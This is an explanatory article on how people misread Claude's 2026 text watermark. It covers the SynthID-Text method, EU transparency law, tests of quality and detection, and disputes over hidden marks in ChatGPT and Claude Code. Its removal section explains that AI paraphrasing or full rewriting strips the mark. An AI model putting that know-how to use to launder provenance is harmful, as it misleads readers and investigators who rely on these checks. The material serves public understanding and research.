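# How public misunderstanding shapes the legitimacy of AI safety measures

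## AI safeguards, and what it means to misunderstand one

An AI safeguard is a technical or legal measure meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some safeguards are visible, such as a chatbot's refusal to give dangerous instructions. Others are hidden from the people they affect, such as a pattern embedded in AI-generated text to mark it. People still form beliefs about hidden measures, based on headlines, the measures' names, and what they know of older tools. Some of these beliefs are false, but they can still affect who uses a product and which laws people support.

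In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) collected the objections that followed, two of which contradict each other. Critics called the watermark useless because anyone could remove it, and dangerous because nobody could. Both complaints appeared in the same online threads. The paper draws on widely read discussions and press coverage and does not count how many people held either view, so the complaints may have come from different people. Still, both led to the same negative verdict on the watermark, and neither fits how the technology works.

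### Three ways to identify AI content

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word will almost certainly not be "sugary", but it could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the choice between those two hardly matters to a reader. Normally an arbitrary random number determines the choice. With a text watermark, the randomness comes from a secret key combined with the few preceding words. Either word can still appear, but someone who has the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced.

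Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google has used in its Gemini products since then. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, scores each using a key and the preceding tokens, and picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher score advances. The detector recomputes the scores for a finished passage and averages them. The average for watermarked text is somewhat higher than chance would predict.

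Because the excess is small, detection depends heavily on the length of the passage. In an idealized case where the key always determines which of two equally good words appears, a person writing without the key would match ten choices in a row about once in a thousand tries, and twenty in a row about once in a million. Real passages are much harder to judge because the detector has only the words on the page, not the alternatives available to the model, and many words had no real alternative. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the key has no effect. Much computer code also leaves little choice about what comes next.

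The detector therefore outputs a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a hit. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags. It also lowers the true-positive rate, the share of marked texts that the detector flags.

A hit means that Claude probably helped produce the words, but it does not establish who the author was. A translation by Claude carries the mark even though the ideas are someone else's, and Anthropic concedes that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude only corrected the punctuation, there may be too little of its wording for the mark to be detected. A miss is even weaker evidence, since the text could be human, too short, thoroughly rewritten, or produced by another company's model with a different key. The mark also does not show whether the text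 is true. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, stress that an invisible watermark encodes only which model the content came from, and that synthetic text can be accurate.

Signed metadata is attached to files and doesn't change the words Claude writes. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a small note recording that Claude made or processed the file, with a cryptographic signature that makes later tampering detectable. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use, and any compatible program can read it without a secret key. A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but the note is stored beside the content and is easily separated from it, for example by taking a screenshot. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google DeepMind's watermark for images, that metadata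 often disappears by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose. A missing note is therefore almost no evidence of a file's origin, and text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold a note.

An after-the-fact detector, such as the commercial product Pangram, is software that estimates from style or statistics whether unmarked text came from an AI. Some detectors are trained on large collections of human and machine writing, while others measure how predictable the passage is to a language model. Because they need neither a mark nor the AI company's help, they can examine text from any model. But they measure how closely text resembles AI writing, and people sometimes write the way machines do. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution guide (Srinivasan, 2024), reported that such tools had mistaken the US Constitution for AI output, and that OpenAI had shut down its own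 detector because of its low accuracy. Those were early tools, so their record is poor evidence about current ones.

People mix the three up partly because "AI detector" covers all of them in ordinary speech, and each takes in some content and returns something like a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues attribute part of the August confusion to people holding the failures of after-the-fact detectors against the watermark, which is checked with a key and does not depend on style. The word "watermark" can also mislead, since a banknote's watermark is visible and authenticates the whole note. The claim that "SynthID" can hold extra information is true of Google's image watermark, whose extra data Gowal and colleagues adapt to different models, users and deployments, but not of SynthID-Text as published. Headlines added to the confusion. The one on Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark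 in your AI-written text* (2026) continued with the warning that "it'll follow you around", although the mark stays with copied text rather than with the person.

### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, that article has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. It exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material.

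The duty does not cover source code, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, although the most prominent complaint in August was that the watermark would spoil code. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply, and that grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers who fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

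The article itself does not mention watermarks. A recital to the Act lists them among several possible techniques, and the Commission's guidelines leave the choice to the provider, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules. The specifics come from the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted. Its signatories commit to marking files with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text outside a file cannot hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark, which signatories must apply to any such text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

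Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) adds that they have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try each company's tool separately. For plain text, however, the Code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts because it is less reliable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview limited to organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, plus some businesses with their own duties under the Act. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but ordinary users cannot check whether a paragraph carries the watermark.

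The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the Code by the end of July 2026 and 266 by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The law requires a detectable mark, but Anthropic chose to sign the Code, which makes that mark a watermark, and to apply it worldwide, saying it had no durable way to limit it by region. The common summary that the EU forced Claude to watermark its text is therefore roughly right but wrong in the details. People who resent the watermark may be resenting a decision made by the legislature, the committee that drafted the Code, or Anthropic.

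### Legitimacy, perceived and deserved

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a measure, and whoever imposes it, is entitled to their acceptance. In *Managing Legitimacy*, the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995) treated legitimacy as a general perception that an organization's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of some community. Because legitimacy is a perception, it may not match the facts. Suchman observed that an organization may stray far from its society's norms and keep its legitimacy because nobody notices. A measure can also lose legitimacy because people wrongly believe it has a defect.

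Whether a watermark deserves acceptance depends on how much it helps against fraud or impersonation, what it costs, and how often it exposes honest writers to false accusations. Opinion polls cannot settle this, and a regulator could in principle win wide support for a watermark that does not work.

Suchman also distinguished the grounds on which people grant legitimacy, and the complaints of August 2026 concern different ones. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, and the charge that anyone can remove the mark challenges it because a useless measure benefits nobody. Moral legitimacy rests on people judging that something is right to do, and a suspicion of surveillance damages it however well the detector performs. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being so familiar that people take a thing for granted, as they do the watermark on a banknote, which hardly anyone questions. Text watermarks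 had little of that familiarity, although Gemini had carried one for two years.

To study how procedure affects legitimacy, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Their view of those authorities depended heavily on whether officials had treated them fairly, which included hearing their side and seeming neutral, and less on whether they got the result they wanted. Software settings differ greatly from courtrooms, so the finding is only a plausible hypothesis for watermarks. More than 187 participants helped draft the Code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Claude's users got a support page days after the legal duty took effect, and no switch to turn the watermark off. If Tyler's account carries over, that could make even people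 who fully understand the watermark somewhat less willing to accept it.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the August reaction came from a deployment nobody could check, not from public misunderstanding. The lack of outside checks is real, but their own review of the evidence finds some of the popular claims wrong, even if those claims were an understandable response to secrecy.

### Being wrong and not knowing

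Someone who gives a wrong answer may hold a false belief or may have no belief on the matter. *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (James Kuklinski, Paul Quirk and colleagues, 2000), a study of what Illinois residents believed about welfare, calls people with no belief uninformed and those who confidently hold a wrong one misinformed. The study found that such wrong beliefs get in the way of correct facts. A misperception, in this sense, is a false belief held with some confidence.

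Surveys often fail to separate people who hold a false belief from people who have no belief at all. Pollsters might ask 100 people whether a text watermark works by inserting hidden characters. (It does not, and anyone can confirm this for Claude by inspecting its output character by character.) Perhaps 20 of them know the answer, 10 are convinced of the opposite, and 70 have never thought about it. If those 70 guess, about 35 will answer yes, and the poll will show 45 percent of the public as misinformed when the true figure is 10. Offering "don't know" as an answer, or asking people how sure they are, removes some of the error.

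In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Matthew Graham (2023) asked people about matters such as climate change and vaccine side effects, recorded how certain they were, and checked whether they gave the same answers later. People with low or middling certainty were close to guessing blind. Even people who said they were 100 percent certain of a falsehood changed their answers a good deal, about as much as people who were certain of uncontroversial falsehoods, such as that electrons are larger than atoms. Graham concluded that most of these answers were "miseducated" guesses, in which people reason from something they half know to a wrong conclusion. He did not ask about AI safeguards, but the problem is probably worse there, since vaccines have been in the news for decades and text watermarks became widely known only in August 2026. A poll on whether Claude's watermark tracks people might mostly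 record what they infer from the word "watermark" when asked.

A rumor, by contrast, is an unverified claim that people pass on while trying to make sense of an uncertain situation, and it may prove true. Some of what people said about Claude's watermark in August was correct, for instance that users cannot switch it off and that it applies outside Europe. Other claims were false, and at least one cannot be checked from outside.

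Covert tracking, the belief that the watermark secretly identifies the user, is the one claim that nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic denies it, and the published method embeds nothing about users. Yet a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to its source by finding which key fits, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no external test would reveal whether it had done so. Outsiders therefore cannot know that this belief is a misperception. Overstated detection is the belief that a detector can prove who wrote a text or catch everything an AI wrote. This is false by Anthropic's own account, and in tests on two open models the detector caught only 39 percent of marked 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

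The two remaining beliefs, that a watermark is easy to remove and that it is permanent, contradict each other. Light editing usually leaves the watermark detectable, while a complete rewrite removes it, so people will have opposite experiences of the same watermark depending on how much they edit. The people arguing in August seldom specified how much editing they had in mind or how long the text was.

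## Which common claims about text watermarks are false

Most claims people made about Claude's watermark in August 2026 can be tested, though often only on other models that use the same published method. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims by what is needed to settle them. Anyone can check some of them with public tools. Others depend on material only the company can supply, such as pairs of answers Claude wrote with the watermark on and off. A few could not be settled even with that material, because they require bodies that do not exist yet, such as an accredited auditor allowed to inspect how the company manages its keys.

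A single claim can fall into two of these groups. Researchers can test today whether watermarking lowers quality in SynthID-Text, because Google has released the code and they can run it on open models. They can't do the same for Claude, because Anthropic has neither published its settings nor released matched answers. In August, people on both sides often treated evidence about the method as settling the question about the product. The verdicts below concern the published method, except where a test used Claude.

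### Hidden characters and extra tokens

The claim that the watermark consists of hidden characters is false, because Claude's output contains none. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, described academics asking "is it zero-width characters?", which take up no space on the screen, and whether a search pattern could strip them out.

Some users also worried that watermarking would make them pay for extra tokens. It doesn't, and anyone can read the token counts in Claude's public interface. Watermarking does take a little computing time. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced SynthID-Text, reports a slowdown of 0.57 percent on a small open model.

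The academics' third question was whether the plagiarism checker Turnitin would finally work. Turnitin's AI detector works after the fact and doesn't look for watermarks, so Claude's watermark makes no difference to it. A university could apply for access to Anthropic's own detector, since Anthropic now lists educational organizations as eligible for the private preview.

### Writing quality

*Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*, published by the news site 404 Media, accused AI companies of seeing words as interchangeable. A good writer may well care whether the sky is "overcast" or "grey", but Claude was already settling such choices with a random number before the watermark was introduced. The objection therefore applies to how language models write in general. An objection to the watermark itself would have to show that using a key gives worse results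 than using an ordinary random number.

A watermark need not change a word's average probability, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60 percent and "grey" 40 percent, and the software draws two candidates for one round of the knockout tournament. Both will be "overcast" 36 percent of the time and both will be "grey" 16 percent of the time. In the remaining 48 percent, the candidates differ and the software uses the key to choose between them. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1, which depends on the preceding words. If "overcast" has the higher score, its overall chance rises to 84 percent. If "grey" does, the chance of "overcast" falls to 36 percent. Half the time the scores are equal and the chance stays at 60 percent. The two unequal cases are equally common, so the average is still exactly 60 percent.

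The key can strongly influence an individual word choice without changing the overall frequency the model gave each word. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary. It requires exactly two candidates per match. With more than two, the watermark is easier to detect, but word frequencies shift and the text gets somewhat worse. Google uses the non-distortionary setting in Gemini. Anthropic's description of its watermark fits that setting, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

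The largest test of whether watermarking affects quality used Gemini's live traffic. Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percent. Both differences slightly favored the watermarked model, and neither was statistically significant. Google ran this test on its own product and published only the totals, which could hide a problem confined to one kind of writing. Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller study and published its data. Human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

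Nemecek and colleagues then tested the method without Google's involvement. They gave 500 open-ended prompts to two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and collected three answers to each: one with the watermark, one without it but with the same random seed (the number that starts off the random draws), and one without it and with a different seed. The third answer is needed because two ordinary answers to the same prompt already differ, and the watermark matters only if it changes the text by more than that.

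The watermark did not reduce the quality of the text in this test. It changed perplexity, a rough gauge of fluency based on how well another language model predicts a text, by 0.3 percent on both models, while changing the seed alone changed it by 1.5 percent on Llama. An AI judge that compared the answers blind called most pairs a tie and gave the marked ones an overall win rate of 50.1 percent on Gemma and 51.5 percent on Llama, both within the 45 to 55 percent range that the researchers had decided in advance to count as equivalent. A human panel might notice things that an AI judge misses, but the result agrees with Google's human ratings.

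Text watermarks have one real drawback, which neither side made much of in August. With a fixed key, the watermark favors the same next words whenever the preceding words are the same, so several answers to one prompt come out more alike than they otherwise would. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety. A user might notice it after asking separately for ten advertising slogans, but not from reading a single answer.

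The claim that watermarking lowers the quality of prose is false for the published method. It is probably false for Claude too, but the evidence for that is Anthropic's own statement that internal testing showed no effect.

### Code

One wrong symbol can break a program, but this mostly counts against the complaint that a watermark would spoil code. Where only one symbol will work, the model usually gives it a high probability, which leaves the watermark little room to change the output. When one token has a probability of 99 percent, for example, the two candidates in a match are the same token about 98 percent of the time, and the key then cannot affect the result. Anthropic also says that it does not apply the watermark where the output has to be exact, and that the mark can still appear in places such as code comments.

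The complaint has a basis in research on other watermarks. Some methods directly raise the probability of favored tokens, which can lead a model to output a token it otherwise wouldn't have. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study in which such a watermark lowered the share of generated programs that passed their tests. In that study, applying the watermark only where several tokens were plausible recovered most of the loss.

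The effect was smaller with SynthID-Text. Nemecek and colleagues had the same two models solve 364 programming problems, ten times each. On Gemma, 61.8 percent of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4 percent of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7 percent and 63.8 percent. Changing the seed produced no comparable drop, so the three-point loss was probably not noise, and its margin of error extended just past the researchers' five-point limit for equivalence. They offer no explanation for the loss. The method preserves word frequencies only on average over many keys, so one particular key may happen to favor a bad option in a choice that comes up often in programs.

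The claim that watermarking unavoidably breaks code is false, though it is partly true that watermarking can make code slightly worse. Coding models have improved a lot since Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which date from 2024. When a model is more certain of the right token, the watermark key has less influence on the choice, so the effect may well be smaller on current systems. No one has published that comparison.

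### What a detector can tell

The claim that a detector can prove authorship or catch everything an AI wrote is false. Nemecek and colleagues measured a detection rate of 39 percent on 200-token passages, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Detection rose only to between 56 and 59 percent at 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

The detector barely worked on code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it scored the marked one higher about 55 to 57 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. For full-length prose, the figure was 78 to 82 percent. Between a quarter and a third of the marked programs were identical to their unmarked versions, so they contained nothing to detect. People who feared for their code were therefore worried about the wrong thing, because the watermark is mostly undetectable in code.

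Even for prose, an editor or teacher cannot tell from these rates alone how likely it is that a flagged text carries the mark. That also depends on how common marked texts are among those they check. If p is the share of checked texts with the mark, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an editor runs 10,000 texts of about 400 tokens each through a detector with a true-positive rate of 56 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If a tenth of the texts are marked, the detector flags 560 of the 1,000 marked texts and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so about 86 percent of its flags are right. If only one text in a hundred is marked, the same detector flags 56 marked texts and 99 unmarked ones, so only about 36 percent of its flags are right.

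| Share of texts with the mark | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged texts that carry the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,800 | 50 | 98% | 31% |
| 10% | 560 | 90 | 86% | 5% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% | 0.4% |

A stricter threshold would make a watermark detector's flags more reliable. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of AI watermarking, that the error rates researchers report for after-the-fact detectors typically stay above one in a thousand and have no theoretical guarantee. The operator of a keyed detector can calculate how often unmarked text would reach a given score by chance and can aim for a much lower rate of false flags, but will then miss more marked texts. If a detector wrongly flagged one unmarked text in 100,000 and still caught a fifth of the marked ones, more than 99 percent of its flags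 would be right even when only 1 percent of texts were marked.

An operator who relies on a preset threshold can wrongly flag far more than 1 percent of human texts. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) ran an open-source version of SynthID-Text with a fixed cutoff, and it flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4 percent. It also recognized only 6 of 30 watermarked texts and labeled the other 24 "uncertain" rather than clean. The sample is small, but it shows how much error rates depend on the setup.

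All of these figures come from open models and public code. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published error rates for the detector it runs, so the true numbers for Claude could be better or worse. This uncertainty matters most to writers who could be accused because of a false flag.

A correct flag is also easy to misread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams that used Claude only to clean up, translate or format press releases might leave an AI signature in them. This is partly true. Translations carry the mark, but light corrections probably leave too little of it to detect.

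The absence of a flag is weaker evidence that a person wrote the text than most people assume. In the table's first row, where half of the texts are marked, nearly a third of the texts the detector doesn't flag still carry the mark. That share excludes AI text that was never marked, such as text from a Claude model before Anthropic added the watermark to it, or from a company that applies no mark. Anthropic also warns that six of its older models may not mark their output reliably when a developer changes certain settings that control how they pick words. Dathathri and colleagues concede that a watermark is also hard to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own machines. Someone determined to hide their use of AI has the most reason to choose such a model, so the texts an investigator most wants to catch are also the most likely to go unflagged.

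### Removal

The claims that text watermarks are easily removed and that they are permanent are both false as stated. In Google's tests of SynthID-Text, each token's score depended on that token and the four before it, so changing one token affects only five scores. Ten scattered changes in a 400-token passage would affect at most 50 scores, an eighth of the total. A complete rewrite removes the watermark entirely, though Anthropic remarks that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated.

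Between those extremes the evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns other watermarks. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) randomly altered 40 to 50 percent of the tokens in text from two models and could still reliably detect their watermark from 35 tokens. But they had designed it to withstand such changes, and human editors do not change words at random. They could detect only about a quarter of the responses from an instruction-following model, whose answers are more predictable.

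Paraphrasing weakens a watermark, though perhaps less than people expect. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) found that people who reword a passage tend to keep fragments of the original. The paper tested a watermark that shifts word frequencies. After thorough human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find it, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A rewrite that makes the watermark undetectable in a single paragraph might therefore leave it detectable in a long report.

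SynthID-Text seems to hold up less well against rewriting by software. Tamim and Khan had a small AI model paraphrase their marked texts. The detector missed 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts it had previously recognized. All 59 came from the same six originals, so the 98 percent miss rate is less precise than it looks. They also cite WaterPark, a much larger benchmark in which moderate paraphrasing reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8 percent of marked texts to 49.8 percent. Translation also weakens the mark.

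Theory also gives a reason to doubt that watermarks are permanent. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that anyone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can eventually remove any watermark that leaves the text's quality intact. Removal may still be slow or difficult.

Nemecek and colleagues treat survival under light editing as a refutation of the claim that watermarks are "easily removed". That overstates the watermark's durability a little, since having software reword a page takes hardly more effort than correcting it by hand. "Easily removed" is closer to the truth than the claim that watermarks are permanent, but that doesn't make the mark useless. Many people who paste AI text into an email or a product listing have no reason to disguise it, and their text will keep the mark. The complaint about permanence has some merit for them, because they cannot turn the watermark off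 and it survives copying. Nobody has yet published a removal test against Claude's own detector, although independent researchers can now apply to use it.

### Tracking

Outsiders cannot tell whether the watermark secretly identifies users. The published method embeds no user data, but a company that gave each customer a separate key could identify who generated a text by running its detector with every key and finding the best match.

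People who heard "watermark" and thought of tracking had some reason to. Researchers have worked openly on such tracing for years. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) sets out a formal design for a procedure that identifies the users who generated a text, even if several of them combine their outputs. Tracing is also an old use of watermarks outside AI. Fernandez's *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) recounts how film studios mark each copy they send out so that they can find the source of a leak.

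Tracing gets harder as the number of customers grows, because each additional key adds another chance of an accidental match. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a limit on false matches that rises with the number of keys. With 100,000 keys and a false-positive rate of 1 percent for each, an ordinary human text would match about 1,000 customers by chance. To keep the overall rate at one in a million, each key could match by accident only once in 100 billion tries, which requires more text.

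It is feasible to trace a watermarked text to the user who generated it. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 watermarked texts, then added unused keys to bring the total to 100,000 keys. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, they identified the right user about half the time and never identified a wrong one. These results hold only for unedited text. A company with many millions of customers would need longer passages, but if it already suspected ten people, it would have only ten keys to test.

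*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) provides the strongest outside evidence about Claude's keys. Desyatirikov gave Claude models a short phrase such as "I ate" followed by a 40-digit number, and asked them thousands of times to complete the sentence with one of four fruits. Only the last digit of the number varied. That digit should have little effect on an ordinary model's choice of fruit, whereas a watermark that depends on the preceding tokens would favor different fruits after different digits. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, which carried the watermark, chose kiwis about 70 percent of the time after a 1 or a 2 and about 20 percent of the time after a 3, 5 or 6. Two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked showed no such pattern. By November, Anthropic had marked both, and one of them, Sonnet 5, showed nearly the same preferences as Fable.

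Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark with keys shared by several models is the most plausible explanation, but he does not treat it as proven. Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which made its result inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. An open model with no watermark produced a shift of similar size. Haiku 4.5, the other newly marked model, still showed nothing.

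Desyatirikov did not compare accounts, so keys shared by several models could still differ between customers. If two customers sent the same requests and got clearly different patterns, that would be evidence of separate keys. Nemecek and colleagues may therefore slightly overstate their case when they write that no external experiment can tell separate keys from shared ones. But the test could not rule out separate keys, because even if a hundred accounts all showed the same pattern, Anthropic might have given another account its own key.

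A company could trace its users without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues describe another way to identify AI text, which is to store everything a model writes and search the records for a match, but they note that this raises privacy concerns. Users who worry about tracing therefore have at least as much reason to ask what a company stores about their conversations, and for how long, as to ask about its watermark keys.

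## Three disputes over hidden marks, 2025 to 2026

AI users had already argued over two other hidden marks before they heard about Claude's watermark. The first appeared in ChatGPT's text in April 2025 and was probably not a watermark. The second was in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where people correctly suspected covert tracking. Anthropic confirmed the tracking about six weeks before asking people to believe that its text watermark tracks nobody.

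### Odd spaces in ChatGPT's text

On April 20, 2025, the education company Rumi reported that OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models were leaving unusual characters, called narrow no-break spaces, in their long answers. These look much like ordinary spaces on screen but have a different code in Unicode, the standard that numbers every character. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) recount in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* that the characters survived pasting into Google Docs and that people took them for a hidden watermark.

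Rumi was right about the characters, and anyone with a program that displays character codes could check. The dispute was over why they were there. OpenAI told Rumi that they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" (training that rewards a model for good answers), not a watermark. Rumi published its post on April 20 and added this reply two days later.

Readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News reached a similar view the same day. In the thread *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025), several pointed out that the spaces appeared in phrases such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion". A no-break space keeps the two halves of such a phrase on the same line, and careful typesetters use one there. One reader granted that a human author would almost never bother to. The spaces could therefore be a clue that someone had pasted text from a chatbot, even if OpenAI never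 meant them as one.

The suspicion was plausible, because organizations do hide marks in characters. Others in the thread recalled that Tesla had varied the spaces in internal emails to find out who was leaking them, and one described an employer who had done the same with look-alike letters. In the character-based watermarks that Nemecek, Xu and colleagues study, a secret key determines which characters to swap or where to insert invisible ones, so the positions would look arbitrary to a reader. The spaces in ChatGPT's text instead followed a typesetting rule, which is the best outside evidence for OpenAI's explanation. Outsiders can't inspect the training, so they can't completely rule out a crude deliberate mark, but such a mark would work poorly because a simple find-and-replace deletes it.

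Some observers did not accept the denial. In a blog post titled *Unseen Marks*, the analyst firm Aragon Research quoted OpenAI's reply and argued that the placement was too systematic to be random. The placement was systematic, but so is a habit picked up in training. The firm also cited the timing, since OpenAI had reportedly just begun testing watermarks on images. It then asserted, without giving evidence, that OpenAI had put a text watermark into production and was now "back pedaling".

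Others accepted OpenAI's explanation but kept using the word "watermark". In *ChatGPT Watermarking Explained*, Hitches tells readers that the characters are training artifacts, but the same page promotes a tool for removing ChatGPT's watermark. His list of "invisible" characters also includes the em dash, which is visible.

### The date line in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. With each request, it sends Anthropic a system prompt, which is background text for the model that includes the day's date. On June 30, 2026, a web developer known as Thereallo published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, an analysis of the program's code. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The analysis showed that the program could secretly change the punctuation of the date line.

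The program first checked whether the user had set a custom address for sending requests. Most users had not, so it left the line unchanged for them. A company might set one to send all its traffic through its own server, and a researcher might set one for an experiment. Customers of resellers that sell access to Claude without Anthropic's permission also connect this way.

If there was a custom address, the program checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the address was on a hidden list, and whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, such as DeepSeek or Zhipu. If the time zone matched, the program changed the dashes in the date to slashes. The results of the other two checks determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes appeared in "Today's". Two date formats and four apostrophes make eight combinations, or three bits of information.

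Three bits can sort requests into groups but can't identify a person. The marker wasn't needed for identification, because the same block of text could include the user's email address in plain text. Claude Code concealed the fact that it was classifying some of its users. It also stored its two lists scrambled, so a simple text search would not find them. One entry on the address list was "cn", which matches every address in China's national domain.

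According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the marker before Thereallo did and traced it to a version released on April 2, whose release notes did not mention it. Schmalbach described the same trigger and altered line in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*.

Anthropic did not dispute the finding. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the marker was an "experiment" the team had launched in March to stop abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He added that the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would do so in the next day's release. Outsiders can't verify that intention, but they do know that the code stayed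 in the program for about three months and was removed within days of its discovery.

Exaggerated versions of the story appeared just as quickly. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Hid Invisible Watermarks in Every Prompt for 3 Months* was wrong about "every prompt", because the marker was inactive for anyone using Anthropic's normal address, including Thereallo. The article presented the discovery as an argument for building software without code, which the site promotes.

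The usual summary, that Claude Code flagged Chinese users, is closer to the truth but still imprecise. A developer in Berlin whose requests went through a server with a Chinese address would have triggered the marker, while someone in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's own address would not. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary describing the targets as users in China or behind Chinese proxies. The entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident includes a sentence about a boss's use of AI projections, which seems to belong to another story.

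The dispute had consequences within the week. In *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, Belanger (2026) reports for Ars Technica that the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work on July 3. Alibaba's memo cited "back-door risks". A back door usually means a way for outsiders to get into a system, but the marker only sent information out. LegitMichel777 had warned that a program with this much access to a computer could be abused for remote control, but nobody had found Claude Code being used that way. Alibaba also had other reasons to avoid Claude Code, since Anthropic had accused it in June of the largest distillation attack yet on Claude.

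Thereallo's judgment was milder than much of the coverage. Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" and granted that a company has good reason to look for resellers, but objected to the secrecy, because Anthropic could have sent the same signal openly and documented it. Hiding the signal, Thereallo wrote, "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". A serious adversary could also have easily avoided the check, so it would mostly have caught ordinary developers with unusual setups. The story was especially awkward for Anthropic because, as Belanger notes, the company had refused to let the US government use Claude to surveil Americans. By July 8 the legal technology site eDiscovery Today had summarized Belanger's report under the headline *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance Rings Hollow with Secret Claude Tracker Discovery* (2026).

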